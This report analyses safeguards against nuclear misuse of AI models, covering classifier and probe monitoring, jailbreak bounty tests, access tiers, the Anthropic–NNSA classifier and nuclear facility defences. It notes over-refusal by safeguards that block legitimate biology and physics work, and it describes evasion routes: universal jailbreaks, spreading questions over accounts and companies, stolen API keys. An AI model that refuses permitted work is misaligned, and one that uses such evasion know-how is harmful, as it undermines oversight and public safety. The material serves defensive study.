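| Accuracy | Blocked fewer attacks and refused more ordinary requests than trained classifiers | Best in the 2025 comparison | Close to a small trained classifier, with more false alarms on harmless science |

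Sharma and colleagues tried three prompted classifiers: one with instructions only, one that reasoned before deciding and one with 32 worked examples. Their trained classifiers blocked more attacks, refused fewer ordinary requests and used less computing power than any of the three. Training also lets a developer correct a specific mistake by adding examples of it.

Probes need far less computation than separate classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on an open model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate classifier, with 4 billion parameters, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

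The researchers adapted the probe to work while the model was still answering. Each training exchange had a single label, although a harmful exchange may begin harmlessly, so they gave most weight in training to the tokens where the probe was most confident of harm. They also averaged its score over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a block.

Probes and trained classifiers tend to make different mistakes, so averaging their scores caught more attacks than either did alone. But a probe reads the model's activations, and only whoever runs the model has access to those. A business that uses the model over the internet can add its own classifier but not a probe.

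### The Constitutional Classifiers studies

The most detailed public evidence on classifiers comes from these two Anthropic studies. Both looked for "universal jailbreaks", prompting methods that reliably get detailed harmful answers to most questions in a subject. Sharma and colleagues chose this target because a novice attempting a long technical process would need reliable help at nearly every step.

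The researchers began with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. A model without refusal training wrote questions and answers for each kind, and the researchers translated, paraphrased and otherwise varied them. They trained an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples and on harmless conversations written by contractors. To cover a new threat, a developer can add a category to the list and generate more examples.

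For the first test, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a method that would get a guarded model to answer ten questions about CBRN weapons. It invited 405 people, and about 183 of them actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. However, the prototype safeguards refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, so they were far too strict to use.

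The researchers then tested a sample of the participants' prompts, adding one layer of protection at a time. With no safety training, the model gave harmful answers to about 16 per cent of the prompts. Refusal training reduced this to 14 per cent, an input classifier to 2 per cent, and both classifiers together to 0.5 per cent. The starting figure is low, probably because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards. Refusal training may also work better against ordinary requests than against prompts written to defeat AI safeguards. Even so, the classifiers accounted for most of the reduction in harmful answers to people trying to get around the safeguards.

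A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was practical to run. In an automated test with unfamiliar attacks, it cut the attack success rate from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It required 23.7 per cent more computation and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, or about 19 conversations. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. Extending the same design to the wider CBRN list inconvenienced more users, with a false-refusal rate of about 1.74 per cent.

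The separate classifiers in this design could miss answers that looked harmless without the question that produced them. In the 2026 study, Cunningham and colleagues replaced these classifiers with an "exchange classifier" that judges question and answer together. This took more compute, so they added a first check that needs less and sends only suspicious exchanges to the exchange classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe.

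| System | Computing cost of the controls (first row = 100) | Serious failures found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073 per cent |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038 per cent |
| Small classifier, then larger classifier | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036 per cent |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050 per cent |

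A serious failure here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight CBRN questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The first row shows a rebuilt version of the earlier design, so its refusal rate differs from the 2025 figures.

The final system's probe scores all traffic and sends about 5.5 per cent of it to a second-stage classifier. The system then blocks an exchange if the weighted sum of the two scores, 0.55 times the probe's plus 0.45 times the classifier's, is too high. During a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, it flagged one query in 2,000. If the design in the first row cost about as much as the 2025 one, the new controls would add less than 1 per cent to the cost of running the model.

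The saving is certain, but the gain in security over the other new designs is less so. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts, when they would have been expected to find between one and two at the two-classifier version's failure rate. Cunningham and colleagues also acknowledge that experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-classifier version, using automated tools and much effort.

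The focus on universal jailbreaks suits some threats better than others. Sharma and colleagues illustrate its benefit with a many-step process in which an attacker has a 60 per cent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If there are ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. In practice, an attacker can try again or look elsewhere for the missing steps. An insider at a nuclear facility may already know most of what is needed and want help with only one thing, so the low combined probability is not reassuring in that case.

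### Limits on who may use a model

Access controls depend on the user rather than the content. An identity check may require only a working payment card, or it may confirm that an organisation exists and what its work is for. Tiered access gives customers different capabilities depending on what the check finds. In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a small group, then widens access as it learns how people use the model and how well the AI safeguards hold.

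Anthropic's Mythos-class models show all three. The company at first judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for general release and gave access to only a handful of organisations. It later extended access to about 150 more in over fifteen countries. Fable 5, the first public model of this class, came out less than three months after the initial restricted release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The staged release gave some time to prepare, but not much for a nuclear operator that has to change its security arrangements.

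Anthropic released the current versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026. They are the same underlying model, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that need the model for security work or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through one of two verification programmes. Both versions cost the same. After reading the technical documentation, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that they differ only in Mythos's more permissive safeguards.

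A developer would find it hard to reproduce this arrangement by filtering the training data, because it would need to train two models or use a removable module. With access controls, a biologist and a member of the public share one model, and the company can change either group's access without retraining anything. On some tasks, the restrictions also reduce performance only slightly for ordinary users. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3 per cent. The gap was wider on a coding test of their previous versions, which scored 55.8 and 60.9 per cent respectively.

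Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes more precisely which cybersecurity tasks are restricted. From version 5.1, Fable may look for weaknesses in software but may not write code to exploit them. Requests for exploit code or simulated break-ins go to an Opus model. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to US organisations, and Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, Liu reports enrolling in a similar scheme that OpenAI runs for security specialists.

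The cybersecurity restrictions are relevant to nuclear sabotage, since some routes to a facility's safety systems are digital. However, neither programme is meant for nuclear engineers. The natural credential for a nuclear version would be a job at a nuclear facility or regulator, but insiders are among the people that nuclear security has to guard against, and an identity check that confirms someone works at a plant cannot reveal what they intend.

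### Misuse that Anthropic caught

Anthropic's September 2026 threat intelligence report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases fall into seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which here means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Nuclear misuse is not among them, but this is weak evidence that nobody tried it, because Anthropic selected the most notable and novel cases.

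The report is good evidence that investigators can find serious attackers and reconstruct what they did. They linked one set of accounts to Russian state espionage against more than 20 organisations. Another group, based in China, targeted about 50, including energy companies and government agencies. Its members ran teams of AI agents that kept records from one session to the next, so the pattern extended well beyond any single conversation. In each case Anthropic cut off the activity, strengthened its AI safeguards, and shared intelligence where it thought this appropriate.

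Detection often came late, though. The espionage group had already extracted hundreds of gigabytes of data. Some attackers connected to Anthropic's models with access keys they had stolen from its customers. One group relied on a stolen key for about three weeks, and a lone political hacker used only stolen keys for a month. Their requests appeared under the names of legitimate customers and in one case were mixed in with the customer's own traffic. Controls that depend on identifying the user are weakest against stolen keys.

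Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse involved Anthropic's less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This may be because the strong restrictions on Fable and Mythos worked. But attackers may simply have preferred models with fewer restrictions, or the monitoring may have missed misuse of Fable and Mythos. Fable had also been public for less than three months when the period ended.

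A company cannot tell from the cases it caught what proportion it missed, because those cases would not include careful users who asked little and drew no attention. It could estimate that proportion by having testers imitate attackers on ordinary accounts, without warning the investigators, and recording how many testers the investigators find and how quickly. For nuclear threats, speed would matter as much as the number found, because a referral is useful only if it arrives before the attack.

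### Who runs which control

The developer has the widest choice of controls when it runs its own model. It can use probes, set access tiers, compare activity across customers and ban accounts.

Cloud hosts such as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure also sell access to Claude. They hold the contracts and billing records for customers who buy through them, and Anthropic needs their cooperation to monitor use on their platforms. A host that offers an open-weight model has to run any classifiers, keep any logs and suspend any users itself, because no developer is monitoring the traffic.

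A business that builds a product on someone else's model is often the only party that knows who uses it. The developer may see thousands of users as a single account. The Frontier Model Forum notes that classifiers and end-user monitoring may therefore be relevant to such businesses too. The business also has to protect its API keys and cut off its own abusive users. If it does neither, the developer can only suspend the whole product, which would cut off many innocent users.

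### Privacy

Checking for patterns requires storing conversations, which many customers do not want. When Anthropic made 30-day storage compulsory for Fable 5, the consultancy Forrester warned in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that safety monitoring had moved close to "potential government visibility". Nuclear operators have a further reason to object, because their staff's conversations could contain sensitive details about a site, and a store of them would be worth stealing.

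Anthropic's answer is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which it developed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores conversations in cloud infrastructure it controls, where Anthropic runs automated checks. By default, the customer's own staff carry out any human review. This deals with much of the objection, but it leaves part of the investigation to the organisation under suspicion. That works if the culprit is one employee or a thief with a stolen key, but fails if the organisation itself is malicious. During the gradual rollout, some customers can use the models without any conversations being stored, which leaves little to review later.

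### Blocking legitimate work

False alarms are unavoidable when dangerous requests are rare. If one query in a million is dangerous, a system that catches every dangerous query and blocks one in 2,000 overall would block 500 queries to stop that one. Users working in sensitive subjects would also get far more false alarms than everyone else. Mowshowitz complained that Fable 5 sent a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions to a weaker model.

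Supporters can point out that a developer can quickly reduce unnecessary interventions. By August 2026 Anthropic had changed its biology safeguards so that they intervened 85 per cent less often on harmless questions about medicine and elementary biology. The next version of Fable led to about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for users of Anthropic's coding tool. Passing a request to a weaker model also does less harm than refusing it.

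These figures count false alarms, so they do not show how many dangerous requests now get through. Professionals also gained less than the public did. As Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the model still blocked work in virology and toxicology. A strict nuclear classifier could similarly block reactor engineers' work, since their ordinary questions are close to the sensitive ones.

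### Requests spread over many accounts

Someone who expects monitoring can divide a project into ordinary-looking questions and ask them from different accounts. This method is already common in distillation, where companies may use thousands of fake accounts, according to Anthropic. The problem is severe for theft and sabotage because an attacker has to piece the information together anyway.

Providers can sometimes detect a common purpose behind separate accounts. Anthropic's investigators concluded that several groups of accounts with different tools and habits belonged to one criminal operation, because their methods and aims matched. Identity checks make each new account harder to create, and restricting the most capable models to verified customers limits what a fake account can reach. These measures work best against people who need a lot of help, since an attacker who wants only a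 few answers leaves little activity for investigators to compare.

Spreading the questions over several companies' models is harder to counter. Developers share intelligence about attackers they have identified, but this helps only after one of them has become suspicious. No company can search the others' conversations for the rest of the questions, and privacy would be a strong reason not to let it. If the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer, no company has a record of the questions asked there.

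## The case for governments and developers building safeguards together

A classifier can detect only what its builders know to be dangerous. In biology or chemistry, a company can hire specialists to identify the dangers, but the most sensitive knowledge about nuclear weapons is secret, and the people who have it mostly work for governments. Those governments cannot see what users type into a commercial model and do not control how it answers. Supporters of joint work conclude that neither governments nor developers can build a good AI safeguard against nuclear misuse alone.

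In the United States, the legal obstacle goes beyond ordinary secrecy. Most government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI "Born Secret"?* that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, certain information about nuclear weapons is "restricted data" from the moment anyone produces it, even a student working alone. Anyone who communicates or receives it intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that someone will use it to do so, can face a fine or prison.

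Information drawn from public sources can still be legally restricted. In 1979 the Department of Energy sued to stop *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer had relied on interviews and public information, but the government argued that the article was dangerous because it put certain concepts together for the first time. The court granted a preliminary injunction. Zhang and Henderson think a court could well treat a model's answer the same way, though they note that the 1979 decision is not binding.

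This makes it hard for a developer to test its own model. Someone has to judge whether an answer about weapons is correct, and a correct answer may be restricted data. A company can employ a few people with security clearances, but they are not allowed to share what they learn with colleagues who lack clearances. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* states that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context".

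A developer can build a safeguard without government help by listing worrying topics from public knowledge and training a classifier on the list. Anthropic's researchers did this for CBRN weapons in their Constitutional Classifiers work. But a company working alone has to guess which details matter. It may let through something that a weapons specialist would have recognised at once, or, if it guesses too cautiously, block students and engineers. A government can help most by specifying what to block and what to allow, and by checking that the classifier does so.

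### How Anthropic and the NNSA built the classifier

The best example of joint work is the classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile. Their formal partnership began in February 2024, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's report on the model's tests and risks. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet, trying to get dangerous answers out of it.

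Anthropic and the NNSA worked in a top secret environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* reported that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. The pilot programme ran until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In October 2024, during the pilot, President Biden issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department and other agencies to test AI safety in classified settings. Anthropic did not disclose what the NNSA found.

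After a year of red teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic's staff, so the company could use the specialists' judgement without receiving the secrets behind it. However, Anthropic cannot design the classifier to look for an indicator that the NNSA considered too sensitive to include.

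Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations in real time. They tested it on synthetic prompts because Anthropic could not share its users' conversations with the NNSA and the NNSA could not share classified material. The NNSA supplied some examples, and Anthropic generated hundreds more from them, some concerning and some benign. A company spokesperson put the total at more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

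Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the scores to the NNSA, which checked them against the labels the prompts should have received. Anthropic then revised the classifier, and they repeated the cycle. By August 2025, when Anthropic announced the work, the classifier was monitoring part of Claude traffic as an "experimental addition" to existing safeguards.

Anthropic describes the gap between a security agency and a private company as a harder problem than the technology. Murphy reached a similar view from the policy side in *Two Black Boxes*. After a week in the San Francisco Bay Area with a training programme on AI and nuclear policy, she called for AI developers and nuclear policymakers to learn far more about each other's fields.

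### What the test can show

In the synthetic test, the classifier flagged 94.8 per cent of the harmful prompts and none of the benign ones. Overall, 96.2 per cent of its labels were correct. Anthropic concluded that the system would probably not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The number of benign prompts in the test can be estimated from the percentages, though the estimates here are not Anthropic's own. There were no false positives, so every error was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. These misses made up 5.2 per cent of the harmful prompts and 3.8 per cent of all the prompts, so about 73 per cent of the prompts (3.8 / 5.2) were harmful. In a test of 300 prompts, that means about 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 benign ones.

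A test with 80 benign prompts cannot rule out a fairly high rate of false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged 3.7 per cent of benign conversations, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance (0.963^80) of flagging none of the 80. By the usual statistical standard, a result of no false alarms is therefore compatible with any true rate from zero to about 3.7 per cent.

This range is wide enough to matter because harmful conversations are rare. If, for illustration, one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones, and the classifier would catch about 95 of them. The number of false alarms would depend on the false-positive rate, which the test left uncertain.

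| Benign conversations wrongly flagged | False alarms per million conversations | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 per cent | About 37,000 | 0.26 per cent |
| 1 per cent | About 10,000 | 0.9 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | About 1,000 | 9 per cent |
| 0.01 per cent | About 100 | 49 per cent |

The test result is consistent with both the highest rate, at which fewer than 3 flags in 1,000 would be correct, and the lowest, at which about half would be.

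The true rate across all of Claude's traffic is probably well below 3.7 per cent, because the benign test prompts were presumably about nuclear subjects. Most conversations aren't, and should be easy to recognise as harmless. The upper rows of the table are more relevant to a reactor engineer or a physics student, whose ordinary questions look more like the harmful ones.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on what the flag triggers. A company can tolerate many mistakes if a flag only sends the conversation for further automated review, but if it blocks the answer, even a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would frustrate many physicists.

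The estimate of missed prompts is based on more data, about 220 harmful prompts, so the true detection rate for prompts of this kind is likely to be between 91 and 97 per cent. But Anthropic acknowledges that the synthetic prompts were clear examples, whereas someone with a real plan may be less obvious. Axios reported that Anthropic used synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If both sets were based on the same NNSA examples, the test would have been easier than real use.

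A larger test could settle how often the classifier raises false alarms. To support a claim that the rate is below 0.01 per cent, the classifier would have to process about 30,000 benign conversations without flagging any. Writing that many prompts by hand would be impractical, but Anthropic already has the necessary conversations. It could publish the share of real traffic that the classifier flags and the share of those flags that are mistaken, without revealing users' words or the NNSA's indicators.

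### What happened with real conversations

Early deployment produced false alarms of a kind that had not appeared in the synthetic test. When events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, people asked Claude about them, and the classifier flagged some of these conversations as concerning although the users only wanted to understand current affairs.

Anthropic corrected the labels with a second tool, hierarchical summarisation, which reviews several flagged conversations together. A question about a country's nuclear programme may look suspicious on its own, but other conversations about the same events help to show that it concerns the news. The NNSA did not have to review the conversations, so Anthropic could correct the labels without giving the government any user data.

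Reviewing conversations together is a sensible way to handle a burst of similar false alarms, but it helps less with a false alarm that resembles no other, such as an unusual question from a researcher. It could also cause the tool to miss a dangerous conversation during a nuclear crisis by grouping it with harmless ones. Anthropic has reported the successful corrections but no error rate for the combined system.

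The deployed classifier also flagged deliberately concerning prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test because the testers had not written their prompts with this classifier in mind. But they were employees doing routine tests, and Anthropic has described no case in which the classifier caught someone who was actually trying to build a weapon. Such people may be so rare that a working classifier would seldom flag one. Critics who call the classifier security theatre instead question how much a model could help with a weapon at all.

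### The classifier does not cover facilities

The NNSA's indicators are about weapons development. The classifier should allow discussion of nuclear energy, which would normally include questions about how a power station works. Someone planning sabotage could therefore ask about a reactor without matching any of the indicators, and the classifier might work as designed and still give no protection. Better weapons indicators would not solve this problem, because much of the planning for a theft or sabotage involves no nuclear science.

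Governments and developers could in principle also build classifiers to protect nuclear facilities. As with weapons, people with secret knowledge would write general warning signs, the developer would build a classifier from them, and both sides would test it on invented examples. One agency could advise Anthropic on weapons because the physics is the same everywhere, but the secrets about a facility belong to its operator and national regulator, and they differ from site to site. A facility classifier would therefore need contributions from many organisations in many countries, or warning signs so general that they would also match the work of architects and safety inspectors.

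### What other developers have done

Anthropic said it would share its approach through the Frontier Model Forum so that any developer could build something similar with the NNSA. A spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the tool. The software may well be easy to copy, but the partnership is harder to replicate because each company would want the NNSA to test its own model in a classified setting, and the agency has a limited number of specialists.

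As of December 2026, no public evidence clearly shows that another developer has adopted the classifier. A company might have done so without announcing it, since developers seldom publish details of their monitoring. The Frontier Model Forum's nuclear workstream would be a natural place to share the method.

OpenAI's AI safeguards mainly address biological and chemical threats. It gives nuclear threats a lower priority on the grounds that a working nuclear weapon requires secret expertise, fissile material and specialised equipment. Its framework sorts CBRN capabilities into three tiers but describes the upper two only in terms of biological or chemical threats. OpenAI says it will continue to develop nuclear and radiological threat models and consult national security bodies about how to assess them. This order of priorities is defensible if fissile material is the main bottleneck, but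 it means that OpenAI has no published threshold at which a model's nuclear abilities would call for stronger protection.

The company nevertheless has close links with the laboratories that hold the relevant knowledge.

- Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced a study with OpenAI of how AI might help with biological threats. It did not cover nuclear ones.
- In August 2025, NNSA (2025) announced that OpenAI's reasoning models were running on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network at Los Alamos. Their purpose there is national security research.
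- OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the US national laboratories* describes a wider partnership in which OpenAI researchers with security clearances advise on AI safety. The company expects this to lead to joint safety work on CBRN risks, including nuclear ones.
- A later memorandum between OpenAI and the Energy Department is about scientific work such as fusion energy.

Together these arrangements give OpenAI a model on a classified machine, cleared staff and contact with weapons scientists. That is much of what it would need to test the model for nuclear misuse, but it is not evidence that such testing has happened. A laboratory that uses a model to speed up its own research focuses on how the model can help authorised scientists, and may never examine what information it would give an outsider.

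There is less public evidence in Google's case. It co-founded the Frontier Model Forum, through which it could obtain Anthropic's method. It also has a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, as do OpenAI and xAI, but that work is on military uses of AI rather than protection against misuse.

### Government testing beyond the NNSA

Other government testing of frontier models has expanded, though most of it is not specifically nuclear. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes work with the American and British government institutes that test AI. The company gave the institutes' red teamers direct access to classifier scores, so they could see how close each attempt came to detection and adjust the next one. It sometimes spoke with them daily. A nuclear agency could use the same arrangement to look for weaknesses that a fixed list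 of prompts would miss.

Few governments could take the NNSA's place, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and others would have less secret knowledge to contribute. Britain is the most obvious candidate for similar work because it has both a weapons programme and an experienced AI testing institute. China also has the knowledge, but Chinese and American agencies would be unlikely to compare lists of what they consider most sensitive.

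In 2026 the US government began to review more models. Large technology companies agreed to share theirs for national security reviews, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*. Officials cannot use the reviews to block a release, but the reviews may affect its timing. In August the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency separate from the NNSA, took a key role in a voluntary testing programme. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, reported that the agency's deputy director did not name the participating companies. Broader reviews could make testing models for nuclear risks routine, but only if they include experts on nuclear weapons as well as experts on cyber-attacks.

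### Secrecy and dependence on the government

Outsiders have to take most of this work on trust. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes Anthropic's biological tests at length, including a trial in which biologists with access to the model scored about twice as well as those with only the internet, but it covers nuclear risk in a single paragraph. Anthropic runs no nuclear tests of its own and does not publish the NNSA's results, of which it receives only "high-level metrics and guidance". Its executives therefore have to rely partly on a judgement they cannot examine when they decide whether a model is safe to release.

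Supporters can fairly reply that a detailed public account of the testing would show aspiring weapon-makers which questions are worth asking. That justifies keeping the prompts and answers secret, but it is a weaker reason for withholding which models the NNSA has tested, how recently it tested them, and whether it thought their safeguards were adequate.

A joint safeguard also depends on the government and the developer staying on good terms. In 2024 Axios asked whether such testing would survive the change of president. It did at first, and Anthropic later listed the classifier among its past projects when it announced a scientific partnership with the Energy Department. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic*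 (2026).

The dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic arose because the company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, which had nothing to do with the classifier. But *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026) reported in March that, according to an NNSA spokesperson, the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the company's technology.

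Since the classifier runs on Anthropic's side, it could continue to work without the government, but the company would lose the ability to improve it with secret knowledge. New models can do things that the NNSA did not see in 2024, and indicators based on older models may gradually become less useful.

Anthropic's later documents leave the state of the partnership unclear. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has sections on chemical and biological tests but none on nuclear tests. The NNSA may have continued its tests without the card mentioning them. The compliance framework that Anthropic publishes under a California law does cover nuclear and radiological threats.

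Zhang and Henderson want a process that depends less on private relationships. They argue that informal conversations with officials may work for a few large companies, but that smaller developers will also need to know when a model might contain or produce restricted data. They propose clear federal thresholds, guidance on testing for them, and a defined way to request a government evaluation. They prioritize open-weight models and AI systems that could reconstruct secrets through their own research. They also doubt that restricting information is the right long-term approach. They suggest that if ordinary people gain access to models that can work out nuclear secrets from public sources, governments should perhaps concentrate on the later steps that turn knowledge into a weapon.

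## The case for relying mainly on nuclear security

Zhang and Henderson suggest that governments may need to concentrate on the later steps of a plot, which include getting past a nuclear site's guards, barriers and computer defences. Supporters of relying mainly on nuclear security want to put most of the effort there, whether or not an attacker uses AI.

Case Lackner and Kara conclude that AI developers and the nuclear sector will have to share responsibility for reducing the risk, but they expect the responsibility to fall "disproportionately" on the nuclear sector. They say developers should stop their models from reconstructing non-public information about sensitive areas, and regulators and operators should plan for attackers who can use a frontier model to gather and process information.

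One reason to rely mainly on nuclear security is that facilities differ and operators keep the details secret, which also makes it hard to build a classifier for facilities. Developers can't foresee every kind of misuse, because people use models in so many ways. Users can also disable the safeguards in open-weight models, and some developers may never add any.

A facility's own defences avoid both problems. A vault door is equally strong whether the thief's plan came from a commercial model, an unprotected open-weight model or a former employee. This is the best argument for relying mainly on nuclear security, although a thief with a better plan might still reach the vault sooner or choose a site with a weaker door.

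The argument about who can act does not settle who should pay. AI companies create the new capability, but operators, electricity customers and taxpayers would pay for extra guards. One could leave the protection of facilities to the nuclear sector and still expect AI companies to contribute money or early warnings.

Case Lackner and Kara suggest five starting points for national action:

- giving priority to data security, with strategies that allow for what frontier models can do with data;
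- taking a "systems approach", which means analysing physical protection, computer security and safety together;
- strengthening computer security against attackers who use AI to write code or to pursue goals with little supervision;
- adapting supply-chain security;
- preparing for more sophisticated deception and recruitment of staff.

They warn that a "static, checklist approach" will not keep up with changing models. They also recommend regular informal meetings where developers and nuclear security specialists could share sensitive information without attribution.

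### Detection, delay and response

Physical protection has three functions. Detection means noticing an intruder and confirming that the alarm is real. Delay is the time the intruder needs to get through fences, walls, doors and other obstacles. Response is the arrival of guards or police who are strong enough to stop the attack. The response force arrives in time only if:

delay remaining after detection > response time

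Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has four stages lasting 2, 4, 6 and 8 minutes, and that the response force needs 10 minutes to arrive. If the guards detect the attack at the start, 20 minutes of delay remain. If they detect it after the second stage, 14 minutes remain, which is still enough. If they detect it only after the third stage, 8 minutes remain and the force arrives 2 minutes late, so better sensors around the last barrier would make no difference.

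Suppose that better planning lets the attackers complete each stage in 60 per cent of the time, so that the whole attack takes 12 minutes. Detection at the start still leaves enough time, and detection after the first stage leaves 10.8 minutes, which is just enough. Detection after the second stage leaves 8.4 minutes, which is too little. The operator could raise this to 12.4 minutes by adding 4 minutes of delay at the final barrier. Delay close to the target is especially valuable because the attackers still face it wherever the guards first detect them.

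The operator can make this change without knowing whether the attackers used AI, but needs a realistic estimate of how quickly they could move, which a calculation on paper may get wrong. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, argues that current international guidance treats performance testing too much as a compliance check. NTI's *Modernizing IAEA Recommendations for a Changing Security Landscape* (2026) calls for "force-on-force" exercises, in which a mock adversary tries to overcome the defences, wherever a country has weapons-usable material or a facility whose sabotage could cause a major release. It also recommends that the tests be managed by a unit independent of the one that runs the security system.

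Such exercises could also measure how AI changes the threat to a particular site. In a secure setting, the operator could give one mock adversary team a frontier model and compare its plan with that of a team without one. An AI developer could not run this test alone because it would not have the site's secrets.

### Defence in depth and shared faults

If three independent layers of protection each have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an intruder, the chance that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent, so the chance that at least one detects the intruder is 99.2 per cent.

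If better planning cuts each layer's chance of detecting the intruder to 0.5, the combined chance of detection falls to 87.5 per cent. The intruder's chance of passing unnoticed rises from 0.8 to 12.5 per cent, almost sixteenfold. Adding a fourth layer at 0.5 raises detection to 93.75 per cent. Returning to 99.2 per cent would require seven layers in total at 0.5, or a fourth layer with a detection chance of about 0.94.

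These calculations assume that the layers fail independently. If all the sensors use one power supply or one network, a single fault can disable every layer. A person with authority over all of them could do the same. The last column of the table shows the results with a 5 per cent chance of such a shared fault. Each figure is the result for independent layers multiplied by 0.95, because the layers can detect an intruder only when the fault is absent.

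| Layers | Detection chance of each | Combined chance if independent | Combined chance with a 5 per cent shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 | 99.2 per cent | 94.2 per cent |
| 3 | 0.5 | 87.5 per cent | 83.1 per cent |
| 4 | 0.5 | 93.75 per cent | 89.1 per cent |
| 7 | 0.5 | 99.2 per cent | 94.3 per cent |

With the shared fault, no number of extra layers can raise detection above 95 per cent. The operator would do better to remove the common dependence, for example by giving one layer its own power supply and staff.

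Case Lackner and Kara worry that an AI model might identify a common cause of failure across several types of system. Their systems approach is meant to let the operator find it first. At a site where separate departments handle guards, computers and reactor safety, each may think its own layer is sound and overlook weaknesses that the layers share.

### Computer security and isolated control systems

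Nuclear plant operators protect their most important digital systems largely by isolating them. The 94 reactors at 55 operating plants in the United States depend on digital equipment, but operators keep the systems that support safety and security separate from external networks, including the internet. The Office of the Inspector General at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US nuclear regulator, reports this in *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026).

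Isolation removes the most direct route for a remote attacker, however good the attacker's software. Attackers can still reach a plant through the equipment and software that staff and suppliers have to bring in. Office computers usually have outside connections and may hold information that would help someone plan a physical attack. In 2019 a cyber-attack hit the Kudankulam plant in India. NTI describes the targets as "mission-critical" systems, although the Indian operator said at the time that the infected computer was on an administrative network separate from the critical one.

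AI makes it easier to write attack code, so more people may be able to do work that once needed a specialist. It may also shorten the time between the discovery of a software weakness and its use in an attack. Plants struggle to respond quickly because they must check that a change to a control system is safe before making it. This makes it more important to isolate and monitor these systems, and to be able to keep the plant safe when a digital system is unavailable.

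The operator carries out most of this work, while the regulator sets the requirements and inspects the results. Since 2009 each US operator has needed an NRC-approved cyber security plan. The guidance lists 147 technical, operational and management controls. Of the 55 plants, 54 based their plans on the same industry template, which makes the plans easier to compare but means that a gap in the template could affect all 54. In Britain, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Corporate Plan 2026/27* (2026) lists approving the civil nuclear industry's security arrangements, including cyber security, among the regulator's duties. Operators also depend on national cyber agencies to warn them about attackers they cannot detect themselves.

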